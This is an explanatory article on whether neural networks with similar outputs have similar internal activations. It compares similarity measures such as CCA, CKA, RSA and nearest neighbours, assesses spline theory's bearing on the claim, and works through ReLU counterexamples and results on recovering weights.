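# Do neural networks with similar outputs have similar internal activations?

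## What does it mean for two networks to act alike, and to be alike inside?

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an answer through a series of numerical steps. A training procedure adjusts the numbers used in those steps, called weights, until the network's answers on a set of examples are good enough. Training usually starts from random weights, so two networks that learn the same task end up with different weights, yet they often give nearly the same answers. Machine learning researchers have long asked whether such networks also reach their answers in the same way, and neuroscientists ask a similar question when they compare brain areas, individuals and species.

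Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks grow more alike inside as they become larger and more capable. As part of their case, they cite a theoretical result that they summarize as showing that models with similar outputs also have similar internal activations. Both "similar outputs" and "similar internal activations" have several meanings, and the claim can be true under some of them and false under others.

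### One small classifier

A network might sort email into "spam" and "not spam" using two facts about each message. The input $x_1$ is 1 if the message contains a link and 0 otherwise; $x_2$ is 1 if the sender is unknown and 0 otherwise. Both inputs go into a hidden layer of two units. One unit computes $2x_1$ and the other computes $4x_2$, and each outputs its result if positive and zero otherwise. Units with this rule are called ReLUs (rectified linear units). A unit's output for a given input is its activation, and a layer's activations together form a vector.

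The final layer gives each possible answer a score, called its logit. The logit for "spam" is the sum of the two activations minus 3, and the logit for "not spam" is always 0. A standard formula called the softmax then turns the logits into probabilities by raising $e$ to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum.

| Message | Hidden activations | Logit for "spam" | Probability of spam |
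|---|---|---|---|
| known sender, no link | (0, 0) | −3 | 5% |
| known sender, link | (2, 0) | −1 | 27% |
| unknown sender, no link | (0, 4) | 1 | 73% |
| unknown sender, link | (2, 4) | 3 | 95% |

The four activation vectors, stacked as rows, are the hidden layer's representation of these four messages. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), a survey of more than 50 ways to compare networks, also defines a representation as a table with one row per input and one column per unit. A network therefore has one representation per layer, and any statement about these representations depends on which inputs were used.

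### Four senses of "similar outputs"

Equal accuracy is the loosest sense in which two networks can act alike. Two classifiers that each get 90 of 100 test inputs right can disagree on anywhere from 0 to 20 of them. They disagree on none if they give the same wrong answers to the same ten inputs, and on 20 if they err on entirely different inputs. They cannot disagree on more than 20, because at least one of them is wrong wherever their answers differ, so the rate of disagreement never exceeds the sum of the two error rates.

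A stricter standard is equal predictions, meaning that both networks rank the same answer first on every test input. Accuracy pushes networks towards this, since two classifiers that are each 99% accurate can disagree on at most 2% of inputs. To separate this effect from any further similarity, Klabunde and Lemmerich devised a score, which Klabunde and colleagues include in their survey. It rescales the observed disagreement so that 0 is the lowest value the two error rates allow and 1 is the highest. Two 90% accurate classifiers that disagree on 8% of inputs score 0.4, and two 99% accurate classifiers that disagree on 1% score 0.5. The more accurate pair agrees far more often, but its predictions are slightly less alike after adjusting for accuracy.

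Nearly equal probabilities ask for more again. If one network gives "spam" a probability of 51% and another gives it 99%, they make the same prediction with very different confidence. The usual gauge of such a gap is the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_c p_c\log\frac{p_c}{q_c},$$

where $c$ runs over the possible answers. With natural logarithms it comes to 0.62 if the confident network supplies $p$ and to 1.57 if the hesitant one does. Because the order matters, researchers who want a symmetric figure often use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two. There is a small exception to the ladder at this rung: near a tie, probabilities of 50.1% and 49.9% are almost equal and still produce opposite predictions. Equal probabilities also do not mean equal logits. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the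 softmax unchanged, so logits of (1, 0) and (6, 5) give identical probabilities.

All of this concerns behaviour on a particular test set. In the strictest sense, though, two networks act alike only if they compute the same function, giving the same output for every possible input. Farmahinifarahani and Lopes (2023), in *Black Boxes, White Noise*, distinguish the function, which is the input-output behaviour, from the model, which is one implementation of it. In their terms, two functions that match on 9,000 of 10,000 inputs are similar but not equivalent. Klabunde and colleagues warn that high agreement may reflect easy inputs, and that differences tend to appear on inputs unlike the training data. A finite test cannot by itself establish that two networks compute the same function, so showing this requires an argument from their weights.

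### Why unit-by-unit comparison fails

The logit for "spam" means the same thing in any spam filter, so we can compare it directly across networks. Hidden units have no fixed meaning like this. If we swap the two hidden units of the small classifier, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, every output stays the same. But the first unit now produces (0, 0, 4, 4) over the four messages instead of (0, 2, 0, 2), and the correlation between those two lists is exactly zero. If we compared the two first units, we would find no relation between a network and a reordered copy of itself. A layer of ten units has more than 3.6 million possible orderings, and we have no reason to expect two training runs from random starts to produce the same one. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) lists this lack of natural correspondence between units as a key obstacle to analysing hidden layers.

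Several groups have compared networks by first finding the best pairing of their units. This corrects for units that are in a different order, but not for units that combine the same quantities differently. For example, one network might represent two quantities in separate units, while another represents their sum in one unit and their difference in another. No pairing matches these units perfectly, even though the two layers carry the same information.

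Most measures therefore compare whole layers, and each is designed to ignore certain changes. A measure is invariant to a change if the change never alters its score. The most important kinds of change are nested. Reordering the units is a special case of an orthogonal transformation, which rotates or reflects the activation vectors and preserves all distances and angles. Orthogonal transformations and uniform scaling are in turn special cases of an invertible linear map, which can also stretch some directions more than others, distorting distances and angles in any way that another matrix can undo.

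How much a similarity measure should ignore depends on the case. Klabunde and colleagues give the example of word representations with interpretable axes, such as one from "dark" to "bright", where a rotation destroys the axes' meaning. They also point out that measures that ignore such changes do not suit outputs, because a measure that ignores the order of the output values would treat two networks as equivalent even when they give different answers with full confidence.

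### Measures of internal similarity

Let $X$ and $Y$ be two layers' representations of the same $n$ inputs, after subtracting each unit's average from its column.

The linear regression score is the share of variance in $X$ explained by predicting every unit in $X$ as a weighted sum of the units in $Y$. The score depends on direction, since $Y$ may predict $X$ better than $X$ predicts $Y$. Any invertible linear map of $Y$ leaves the score unchanged, but for $X$ only rotation, reordering and overall scaling do.

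Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) treats the two layers symmetrically. It finds a weighted sum of units in each layer such that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible over the inputs. It then finds further pairs of sums, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and averages the correlations or their squares. Applying an invertible linear map to either layer doesn't change this average. Raghu and colleagues, who applied a variant of CCA to neural networks in 2017, had good reason to want this invariance, because the next layer begins with a matrix multiplication that can cancel any such map and leave the network's behaviour unchanged.

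Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, argue that a measure with this invariance ignores too much. They prove that it gives every full-rank representation the same score once a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs. Full rank means that no input's activation vector is a weighted sum of the others. With 1,000 images and a layer of several thousand units, the score may therefore be uninformative. They add that training is sensitive to stretching, since gradient descent (the usual training method) learns first along the directions in which the data vary most. CCA also discards the distances between inputs, which depend mainly on those directions and tend to be consistent from one trained network to another.

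Their alternative is centred kernel alignment, or CKA. In its linear form,

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^{2}}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\;\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The formula has a second reading. For each layer, draw up the similarity matrix, the $n\times n$ table of inner products between the activation vectors of every pair of inputs. CKA is then the cosine of the angle between the two tables, as *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) explains, and it runs from 0 to 1. Since inner products survive rotation, CKA ignores rotation and reordering, and the denominator removes overall scale. It does not ignore uneven stretching. Kornblith and colleagues show that it resembles CCA with each direction weighted by the variance it carries.

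Neuroscientists had been comparing such tables for longer, under the name representational similarity analysis (RSA). The analyst chooses a way to score how similar two inputs are within a layer, fills in a table for each network, and correlates the entries of the two tables. The choice of score determines which changes to the activations leave the result the same. With Euclidean distances, rotation doesn't affect the result, and neither does overall scale, because the correlation between tables removes it. The original version of RSA scored two inputs by correlating their activations across units, and rotation can change that score. To compare the tables, the original version used Spearman correlation, which depends only on the ranks of the entries, whereas *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) uses Pearson correlation,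 which depends on their sizes.

The mutual nearest-neighbour score discards more of the table. For each input $i$, let $S_X(i)$ be the set of the $k$ other inputs whose activation vectors lie closest to its own in $X$, and define $S_Y(i)$ likewise. The score is the average overlap:

$$m_{\mathrm{NN}}(X,Y)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|S_X(i)\cap S_Y(i)|}{k}.$$

With Euclidean distance, the nearest-neighbour score ignores reordering, rotation and overall scaling, but not an arbitrary invertible linear map. It also ignores many nonlinear changes because, as *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) notes, it uses only the identities of the neighbours, not their distances or order. Huh and colleagues chose it partly because they doubt that the precise similarity of an orange to Bill Gates matters much. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes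 the score as capturing local agreement, not global alignment. The score also needs to be compared with a baseline, since two unrelated representations would share about 1% of their neighbours by chance with $k=10$ and 1,000 inputs.

Model stitching tests whether one network can use another's internal representation. An input goes through the early layers of network A, then a small trained connecting layer, then the late layers of network B. *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (2021) defines the stitching penalty as the extra error of this hybrid compared with B. The connecting layer has very low capacity, so that it can translate between representations without improving on them. Stitching ignores any difference between representations that this layer can undo, which for a linear layer means any invertible linear map. But a low penalty is weaker evidence of similarity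 than it looks. After some stitches between distant layers worked surprisingly well, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues suspected in *Model Stitching* (2023) that the connecting layer may find a different representation that happens to give similar results, instead of matching the one B normally uses.

### Two measures, one pair of networks

A second spam filter computes $x_2$ instead of $4x_2$ in its second hidden unit, and its final layer multiplies that activation by 4 to compensate. The two filters therefore give the same output for every input. Their hidden activations over the four messages are (0, 0), (2, 0), (0, 4), (2, 4) in the original and (0, 0), (2, 0), (0, 1), (2, 1) in the new one. Subtracting each unit's average activation gives the points (±1, ±2) for the original and (±1, ±0.5) for the new one.

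CCA gives a perfect 1 because dividing one unit by 4 is an invertible linear map. For CKA, the matrix $Y^{\top}X$ has 4s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere, so the numerator is 16 + 16 = 32. The diagonals of $X^{\top}X$ and $Y^{\top}Y$ are (4, 16) and (4, 1), so the denominator is $\sqrt{272}\times\sqrt{17}=68$. CKA is therefore 32/68, or about 0.47.

| Measure | Reordering of units | Rotation | Overall scaling | Any invertible linear map | Score for the two filters |
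|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | ignores | ignores | ignores | ignores in the predicting layer only | 1 |
| CCA | ignores | ignores | ignores | ignores | 1 |
| Linear CKA | ignores | ignores | ignores | detects | 0.47 |
| RSA (Euclidean distances) | ignores | ignores | ignores | detects | −0.16 (Pearson), 0.5 (Spearman) |
| Mutual nearest neighbours (Euclidean) | ignores | ignores | ignores | detects | 0 for k = 1, 1 for k = 2 |
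| Stitching, linear layer | ignores | ignores | ignores | ignores | no penalty |

The spread comes from how the points are arranged. In both filters, the four messages lie at the corners of a rectangle twice as long as it is wide. In the original filter, the long side separates known from unknown senders, so a message's nearest neighbour is the one with the same kind of sender. In the new filter, the long side separates messages with links from those without, so every message's nearest neighbour changes. At k = 2 the score rises to 1, but this means little because each message has only three possible neighbours.

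The choice of measure matters for real networks as well as for the four-point example. *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (2026) applies RSA, CKA and Procrustes (which rotates one representation onto the other and reports the remaining distance) to 27 representations. The three measures agree on the coarse ordering, but they agree markedly less when the controls are removed. The 16 remaining representations come from trained networks and non-learned features, and comparisons among these are the ones people usually care about.

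There is also no neutral way to choose among similarity measures. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten identical ten-layer image classifiers from different random starts and checked how often each measure matched a layer to its counterpart in another network. CKA succeeded 99.3% of the time, linear regression 45.4%, and CCA between 1.4% and 10.6%, depending on the averaging method. This is a sensible test, but it relies on the assumption that counterpart layers in separately trained networks resemble each other most, which is close to what is in dispute.

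### The question, stated precisely

Klabunde and colleagues reason that if two networks behave differently, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final classification layer accounts for the whole difference. That inference is fairly safe, but they deny the converse, since functionally similar networks may use dissimilar representations. The two spam filters support this second claim when similarity is measured with CKA, but not when it is measured with CCA. The layer also matters. The last hidden layer is only one linear step from the logits, so the outputs might constrain it tightly, while the rest of the network can compensate for peculiarities in an early layer.

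The claim that similar outputs imply similar activations is incomplete until we define both kinds of similarity and choose a layer. Similar outputs could mean equal accuracy, equal predictions, nearly equal probabilities, or the same function on every possible input. Similar activations could mean activations that are the same up to reordering, up to rotation and scale, or up to an invertible linear map, or that merely have the same nearest neighbours. We can then ask which sense of similar outputs, if any, implies which sense of similar activations in that layer.

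## Does spline theory show that similar outputs mean similar activations?

Spline theory doesn't establish that networks with similar outputs have similar activations, although Huh and colleagues cite it for that claim. The theory describes a neural network as a spline, which is a function built from simple pieces that each apply in their own region of the inputs. Its formulas make counterexamples to the claim easy to build, but they also show which facts about the hidden units can be inferred from the outputs.

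### Where the claim comes from

Huh and colleagues make the claim in a single sentence. They credit it to a 2018 work by Balestriero and Baraniuk and give high performance as one reason outputs might be similar. They don't name a theorem, a layer or a measure of similarity. But the claim matters to their argument, because they go on to suggest that the next generation of bigger and better models will be even more alike internally. The citations in their paragraph are also worth checking. One sentence earlier, they credit a comparison of large and small models, apparently by mistake, to Krizhevsky's 2009 report, which introduced the CIFAR-10 collection of small images.

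*Universality*, a university course page by Yao and Feucht (2024), lists the claim among earlier evidence that different models have similar representations. The claim appears in the page's summary of Huh and colleagues, in almost the same words, so the page does not independently support that reading of the 2018 paper.

*A Spline Theory of Deep Networks* (2018), by Balestriero and Baraniuk of Rice University, aims to connect neural networks with approximation theory, which studies how well simple functions can stand in for complicated ones. The conference proceedings list the paper as *A Spline Theory of Deep Learning*. Balestriero and Baraniuk also wrote a much longer version with proofs and further experiments, *Mad Max* (2018).

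### A layer as a choice among flat pieces

An affine function is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. Suppose we take several affine functions and, at each input, keep only the largest value:

$$s(x)=\max_{r=1,\dots,R}\big(\langle \alpha_r,x\rangle+\beta_r\big).$$

Here $\alpha_r$ holds the weights of piece $r$ and $\beta_r$ is its constant. The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which multiplies matching entries and adds the results. Balestriero and Baraniuk call this function a max-affine spline. Its graph is made of flat pieces, and it bends wherever a different piece becomes the largest. The weights and constants determine where the bends are, so there is no need to specify the regions separately.

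A ReLU unit with incoming weights $w$ and bias $b$ outputs $\max(0,\langle w,x\rangle+b)$, so it is a max-affine spline with two pieces, $0$ and $\langle w,x\rangle+b$. The unit is "on" when the second piece is larger than zero and "off" otherwise. A layer of these units is a max-affine spline operator. Max-pooling, which keeps the largest value in a small patch of an image, is one too, with one piece for each entry in the patch.

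Balestriero and Baraniuk then prove that a chain of such layers is also an affine spline, meaning a function with one affine rule per region. The chain isn't always a max-affine spline, because a negative weight in a later layer can turn an upward bend into a downward one. Their theorem covers convolutional, residual and recurrent networks if the units are piecewise affine and convex. The theory can only approximate smooth units such as the sigmoid.

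For a network with one hidden layer, the rule in each region comes straight from the weights:

$$f(x)=\underbrace{W_2D(x)W_1}_{A(x)}\,x+\underbrace{W_2D(x)b_1+b_2}_{b(x)}.$$

The matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$ hold the weights into and out of the hidden layer, and $b_1$ and $b_2$ are the biases. $D(x)$ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every unit that is on at $x$ and a 0 for every unit that is off. It is the only part of $A(x)$ and $b(x)$ that depends on the input, so all inputs with the same on/off pattern share the same affine rule. Each pattern that occurs defines a region, and these regions form the network's partition of input space. In a deeper network, every hidden layer has its own $D(x)$, and the pattern covers all the hidden units.

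### A network worked out by hand

Suppose a network sorts points in the plane into "red" and "blue". Its hidden units compute

$$h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2),\qquad h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1),$$

and its logits are $2h_1-h_2+1$ for red and $-h_1+h_2$ for blue. The first unit switches on the line $x_1=x_2$ and the second on the line $x_1+x_2=1$. These two lines cut the plane into four regions.

| Units on | Red: row of A(x) | Red: constant | Blue: row of A(x) | Blue: constant |
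|---|---|---|---|---|
| both | (1, −3) | 2 | (0, 2) | −1 |
| first only | (2, −2) | 1 | (−1, 1) | 0 |
| second only | (−1, −1) | 2 | (1, 1) | −1 |
| neither | (0, 0) | 1 | (0, 0) | 0 |

At the point (3, 1), the hidden activations are 2 and 3, so both units are on. Working through the layers gives a red logit of 4 − 3 + 1 = 2 and a blue logit of −2 + 3 = 1. The first row of the table gives the same logits in one step. For red, the inner product of (1, −3) with (3, 1) is 0, and adding the constant 2 gives 2. For blue, the inner product is 2, and subtracting 1 gives 1.

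Balestriero and Baraniuk call the rows of $A(x)$ templates, because each logit depends on how well the input lines up with the row for that class. When they gave a digit classifier a handwritten 0, the image's inner products with the templates for 0, 3 and 7 were 32.7, −27.7 and −27.8. A template is also the derivative of a logit with respect to the input, so standard software can compute it for networks of any size. Saliency maps, a common way of visualizing networks, are therefore exact within each region of a piecewise-affine network.

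The constants can matter as much as the templates. At (3, 1), the blue template has the larger inner product, but the constants give red the higher score. In *Mad Max*, Balestriero and Baraniuk removed the constants from a CIFAR-10 classifier trained with biases and batch normalization (a step that recentres and rescales values inside the network). Its test accuracy fell from 80.6% to 34.6%. A classifier trained without biases or batch normalization reached 76.0% using templates alone.

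The partition also gives a way to compare two inputs. For a ReLU layer, the distance between them is the share of units that are on for one input and off for the other:

$$d(x,x')=1-\frac{\text{number of units in the same state for } x \text{ and } x'}{\text{number of units in the layer}}.$$

In the red-blue network, the points (3, 1) and (3, −3) are at distance 1/2 because only the second unit changes state. The points (3, 1) and (300, 100) are at distance 0, although their activation vectors are (2, 3) and (200, 399). This distance depends only on which units are on, not on how strongly they respond.

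Real partitions have many more regions, though far fewer than the number of possible on/off patterns. Balestriero and Baraniuk studied a network with two inputs and a first hidden layer of 45 units. Those units allow about 35 trillion patterns, but their 45 boundary lines can cut the plane into at most 1,036 regions. All the biases started at zero, so every line passed through the origin and the lines formed 90 wedges. After training without batch normalization, there were 573 regions on average, and only 205 contained any training points. With batch normalization, there were 808, and only 305 contained any. Correct answers on the training data are therefore not direct evidence of the affine rule in most of the regions.

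### No theorem compares the activations of two networks

The two papers describe networks as splines, bound how fast their outputs can change, and prove which functions they can approximate. None of these results shows that networks with similar outputs have similar activations.

The confusion most likely comes from the distance between inputs. In their list of contributions, Balestriero and Baraniuk explain that a network treats two "signals", meaning inputs such as photographs, as similar if they lie in the same region of its partition. Replacing "signals" with "models" gives something close to the attributed claim. But this explanation is a guess, since Huh and colleagues don't explain their reading.

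One result does come close to a statement about pairs of networks. Balestriero and Baraniuk consider an ideal classifier that is flexible enough to have any templates it needs at every training input. All inputs have length 1, and the squared lengths of the $C$ class templates may add up to at most $\alpha$ (the form of the limit used in the proof). At the lowest possible training loss, the templates for an input $x_n$ are

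$$+\sqrt{\tfrac{(C-1)\alpha}{C}}\;x_n\ \text{ for the correct class,}\qquad -\sqrt{\tfrac{\alpha}{C(C-1)}}\;x_n\ \text{ for every other class.}$$

With ten classes and $\alpha=10$, the correct class's template is $3x_n$ and the other nine are $-x_n/3$. Any two ideal classifiers trained under these conditions would have the same templates at the training inputs. However, a template is a row of the product $W_2D(x)W_1$, which describes the whole map from input to logit, and many different hidden layers can give the same product. The proof also leaves out the constants, which mattered so much in the CIFAR-10 experiment.

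*Mad Max* compares networks in two experiments, and neither supports the claim that similar outputs mean similar activations. In the first, Balestriero and Baraniuk trained versions of their small two-input network on the same four-class task, using ReLUs, leaky ReLUs (which keep a small slope for negative values) or units that output the absolute value. They report that the partitions and the learned functions were very different. This is only weak evidence against the claim, because the units differed by design and the comparison was visual.

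In the second, more informative experiment, Balestriero and Baraniuk looked up an image's nearest neighbours under their region-based distance in three versions of an image classifier: one trained on correct labels, one trained on randomly shuffled labels, and one untrained. In the first three layers shown, the neighbours looked much the same in all three versions. The three versions could hardly have had similar outputs, so similar outputs can't explain this resemblance. Balestriero and Baraniuk conclude that early layers group images more by visual features than by class. They too compared only a few examples by eye.

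### An assumption that would rescue part of the claim

Similar outputs do imply similar activations under one strong assumption about the last hidden layer. Let $h$ be that layer's activation vector and $z=Wh+c$ the logits. Suppose that two networks have the same $W$ and $c$, and that no column of $W$ is a weighted sum of the others. We can then solve for the activations from the logits, and for every input

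$$\lVert h-h'\rVert\le\frac{\lVert z-z'\rVert}{\sigma_{\min}(W)},$$

where $\sigma_{\min}(W)$ is the smallest factor by which $W$ stretches any vector. If the logits are close and this factor isn't tiny, the activations must be close too. If the networks have different final weights that both meet the condition on columns, equal logits still mean that a linear map plus a constant takes one set of activations to the other.

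This condition requires at least as many logits as hidden units. A ten-class image classifier with 512 units in its last hidden layer can't meet it, but a language model that scores tens of thousands of possible next tokens might. Neither of the 2018 papers makes this assumption, and even if it holds, it doesn't show that earlier layers have similar activations. Training must also give the networks the same final weights, which equal accuracy doesn't guarantee.

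### Two networks that both compute f(x) = x

Without an assumption of this kind, even identical outputs on every possible input are not enough. These two networks each have one input, two hidden units and one output:

$$f_1(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x),$$
$$f_2(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)+1.$$

For any number $u$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(u)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-u)=u$, because exactly one of the two terms is nonzero unless $u$ is zero. So the first network returns $x$, and the second returns $(x-1)+1=x$.

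| Input | Activations in the first network | Activations in the second network | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | (0, 1) | (0, 2) | −1 |
| 0.5 | (0.5, 0) | (0, 0.5) | 0.5 |
| 2 | (2, 0) | (1, 0) | 2 |

At $x=0.5$, the two networks have opposite on/off patterns. Swapping the second network's units would fix this mismatch but create new ones at −1 and 2. The region-based distances also differ between the networks. In the first network, the inputs 0.5 and 2 are at distance 0, while −1 and 0.5 are at distance 1. In the second network, these distances are reversed.

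In the spline formula, both networks have $A(x)=1$ and $b(x)=0$ in every region. Their partitions differ, but the affine rule is the same everywhere, so we can't detect the difference from the outputs. Replacing the 1 in the second network with any number $t$ moves its switching point to $t$ and leaves the output unchanged. For any input other than 0, we can therefore choose a $t$ that puts the two networks in opposite states.

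The example shows that two networks with equal outputs can have different on/off patterns, even after reordering their units. Their activations also can't be matched exactly by a linear map across the whole number line, because any weighted sum of the first network's units can bend only at 0, whereas the second network's units bend at 1. But the activations are similar by linear CKA, which is about 0.95 over the three inputs in the table, because both hidden layers spread the inputs out in roughly the same order. A network with a single input leaves little room for larger differences, and other function-preserving changes can affect CKA much more. The example shows only that such pairs are possible, and training might rarely produce them.

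### What a bend in the function reveals

The switching point in the last example did not show in the output because the two units cancelled each other's bends. When a bend does appear in the output, at least one hidden unit must switch there. For example, $|x|$ has slope −1 to the left of zero and slope 1 to the right. If no hidden unit of a ReLU network switched at zero, the network would follow one affine rule on both sides of zero and could not bend there. Every ReLU network that computes $|x|$ therefore has at least one unit that switches at zero.

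In a network with one input and one hidden layer, a unit $i$ with incoming weight $w_i$, bias $b_i$ and outgoing weight $v_i$ switches at $x=-b_i/w_i$, where it changes the slope of the output by $v_i|w_i|$. If several units switch at the same point, the output shows only the sum of their changes. We can't tell from it how many units switch there or on which side of that point each one is active.

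Having few units can remove this ambiguity. A network with two hidden units that computes $|x|$ must have slope −1 far to the left and slope 1 far to the right. One unit must therefore be on at the far left and the other at the far right, and each contributes a bend of 1. Since the function has a single bend of 2 at zero, both units must switch there. The outputs therefore determine the hidden activations, which are $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, up to the order of the units and a positive scale factor for each.

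A third unit brings the freedom back. The expression

$$2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x-5)+\mathrm{ReLU}(5-x)-5$$

also equals $|x|$ everywhere. At $x=-3$, its activations are (0, 0, 8), and the output is 8 − 5 = 3. It has one unit that switches at zero and two whose bends cancel at 5. So the same function can determine the activations in a network with no spare units and fail to determine them in a slightly wider one.

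### When the function determines the weights

As in the spam filter example, reordering hidden units along with their weights never changes a network's output. In a ReLU network, multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by any positive number $c$ and dividing its outgoing weights by $c$ also leaves the output unchanged, because $\mathrm{ReLU}(cu)=c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(u)$. A negative $c$ would not work, since it would turn the unit on where it used to be off. Mathematicians call these changes symmetries of the network. So at best, the function determines the weights up to reordering and positive rescaling.

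The red-blue network shows how to recover hidden units up to rescaling from the logits alone. As we cross the line $x_1=x_2$ from the region where only the second unit is on to the region where both are on, the red template changes from (−1, −1) to (1, −3). The difference is (2, −2), which is the first unit's outgoing weight, 2, times its incoming weights, (1, −1). The blue template changes by (−1, 1), which is −1 times the same incoming weights. We can't tell an outgoing weight of 2 and incoming weights of (1, −1) from an outgoing weight of 1 and incoming weights of (2, −2), which is the rescaling symmetry. The region where both templates are zero shows which side of each line is the "on" side.

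*Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (Rolnick and Kording, 2020) extends this reasoning to deeper networks. Each unit in the first layer has a flat boundary that spans the whole input space. The boundary of a unit in a later layer is flat within each region but can bend where it crosses the boundary of an earlier unit, because the affine rule feeding it changes there. Rolnick and Kording trace these boundaries by querying the network, which often lets them recover the weights and the arrangement of the units, up to the two symmetries. The method relies on finding the boundaries and the places where they cross, so it cannot recover units whose bends cancel or never show in the output.

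In *Functional vs. Parametric Equivalence of ReLU Networks*, Phuong and Lampert (2020) consider architectures in which no hidden layer is wider than the layer before it. For each one, they construct a network whose function determines its weights up to reordering and positive rescaling, among networks of the same architecture outside a negligible set of exceptions. They don't show that this holds for every network of such an architecture. The result also doesn't cover the two-unit network for $f(x)=x$, which has a freely movable boundary, because its hidden layer is wider than its input.

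Later work suggests that depth makes full recovery less likely. In *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks* (2023), Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick prove that networks without additional, or "hidden", symmetries also exist when no hidden layer is narrower than the input. In their experiments on randomly initialized networks, the probability of having no hidden symmetries falls towards zero as depth increases and rises towards one as width and input dimension increase. Training could change these probabilities.

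Recovering all of a network's weights does not guarantee a high similarity score. The two spam filters differ only by a positive rescaling of one unit, so they count as the same network under these theorems, but their linear CKA is well below 1. The theorems can show that activations match up to the order and scale of individual units. This is a stricter match than CCA requires, but it doesn't preserve the distances on which CKA depends.

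The theorems also assume that two functions are exactly equal throughout a continuous range of inputs, whereas the original claim is about similar outputs. Near-equality is much less informative about activations, and equal accuracy is even less so. For example, a unit with an incoming weight of 1,000 and an outgoing weight of one millionth changes the slope of the output by only 0.001, which an observer with a finite test set would probably miss. But its activation grows by 1,000 for each unit of input, enough to dominate any measure that gives more weight to directions with high variance.

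### Regions as units of explanation

Interpretability researchers, who try to explain how trained networks work inside, have used the partition for a different purpose. *Interpreting Neural Networks Through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) builds on the idea from spline theory that a network applies a single affine rule within each region. Each region is a polytope, a flat-sided shape such as a polygon or a cube. Researchers usually try to assign meanings to individual units or to directions in a layer's activation space, but many of these respond to several unrelated things. Black and colleagues propose interpreting groups of neighbouring regions instead. In experiments on image classifiers and language models, they found that such groups can have a single meaning where directions do not, and that boundaries between regions tend to be denser where the meaning changes.

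Their proposal is about how one network organizes its inputs. If we compared networks by their regions, the two versions of $f(x)=x$ would look different even though they compute the same function, because their boundaries lie in different places. We would have to separate the boundaries that affect the output from those that cancel out.

Researchers still use spline theory to study individual networks. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) reviews it as a way to connect networks to splines, with max-affine splines as the building blocks. Balestriero and Baraniuk argued in *Batch Normalization Explained* (2022) that batch normalization moves the partition's boundaries towards the training data, whatever the weights or labels are. In *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here Is Why* (2024), Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk followed the partitions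 of classifiers over long training runs and found that late in training the boundaries move away from the training examples and gather near the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes. If two classifiers have similar decision boundaries, this process could make their partitions more alike near those boundaries. But similar outputs alone don't guarantee this effect of training, so showing it would require evidence from separately trained networks.

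## Can two networks compute the same function with different activations?

Two networks can compute exactly the same function with very different activations. The ReLU networks for $f(x)=x$ are one example, but a hand-picked pair doesn't show how much activations can vary without changing the function, or what drawbacks that variation has. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) work out both for a simpler kind of network, where they can write down every optimal set of weights for a task.

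### All the optimal weights for a linear task

Their network has two layers and no ReLUs:

$$\hat{y}=W_2W_1x.$$

The first-layer weights $W_1$ produce the hidden activations $h=W_1x$, and the readout weights $W_2$ map them to the output. Without ReLUs, the output depends only on the product $W_2W_1$, so the network can compute only linear functions. Replacing $W_1$ with $QW_1$ and $W_2$ with $W_2Q^{-1}$, for any invertible matrix $Q$, changes the hidden activations to $Qh$ but leaves the output the same, because $Q^{-1}$ cancels $Q$ in the product.

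Training minimises the mean squared error. If the hidden layer is at least as wide as the narrower of the input and output layers, the weights are optimal exactly when

$$W_2W_1\Sigma_{xx}=\Sigma_{yx}.$$

Here $\Sigma_{xx}$ holds the average product of each pair of inputs over the training data, and $\Sigma_{yx}$ holds the average product of each target with each input. Ordinary linear regression has the same condition. The condition doesn't depend on the training method, so the results apply to any optimal network.

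Most tasks leave more freedom than the choice of $Q$. Suppose a network has three inputs and must output the first. The second input varies in the training data but doesn't affect the answer, and the third is zero in every training example. Braun and colleagues call these relevant, irrelevant and unobserved directions. The hidden layer must carry the first input and may also carry the second, as long as the readout ignores the second or cancels it out. The weights on the third input can take any value, because they have no effect on any training example.

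The optimal networks fall into four overlapping classes, which differ in what the weights minimise besides the training error. In the table, the columns of $X$ are the training inputs, and the size of a matrix is the sum of its squared entries.

| Class | What the weights also minimise | Can hidden units respond to irrelevant directions? | Can outputs respond to unobserved directions? | Similarity matrices on the training data |
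|---|---|---|---|---|
| General linear solutions | nothing | yes | yes | many |
| Least-squares solutions | size of $W_2W_1$ | yes | no | many |
| Minimum representation-norm solutions | size of $W_1X$ plus size of $W_2$ | no | yes | one |
| Minimum weight-norm solutions | size of $W_1$ plus size of $W_2$ | no | no | one |

The general solutions include all the others. Every minimum weight-norm solution is a least-squares solution, but a minimum representation-norm solution might not be, because its weights on unobserved directions are unconstrained. The two minimum-norm classes coincide when $\Sigma_{xx}$ is the identity matrix.

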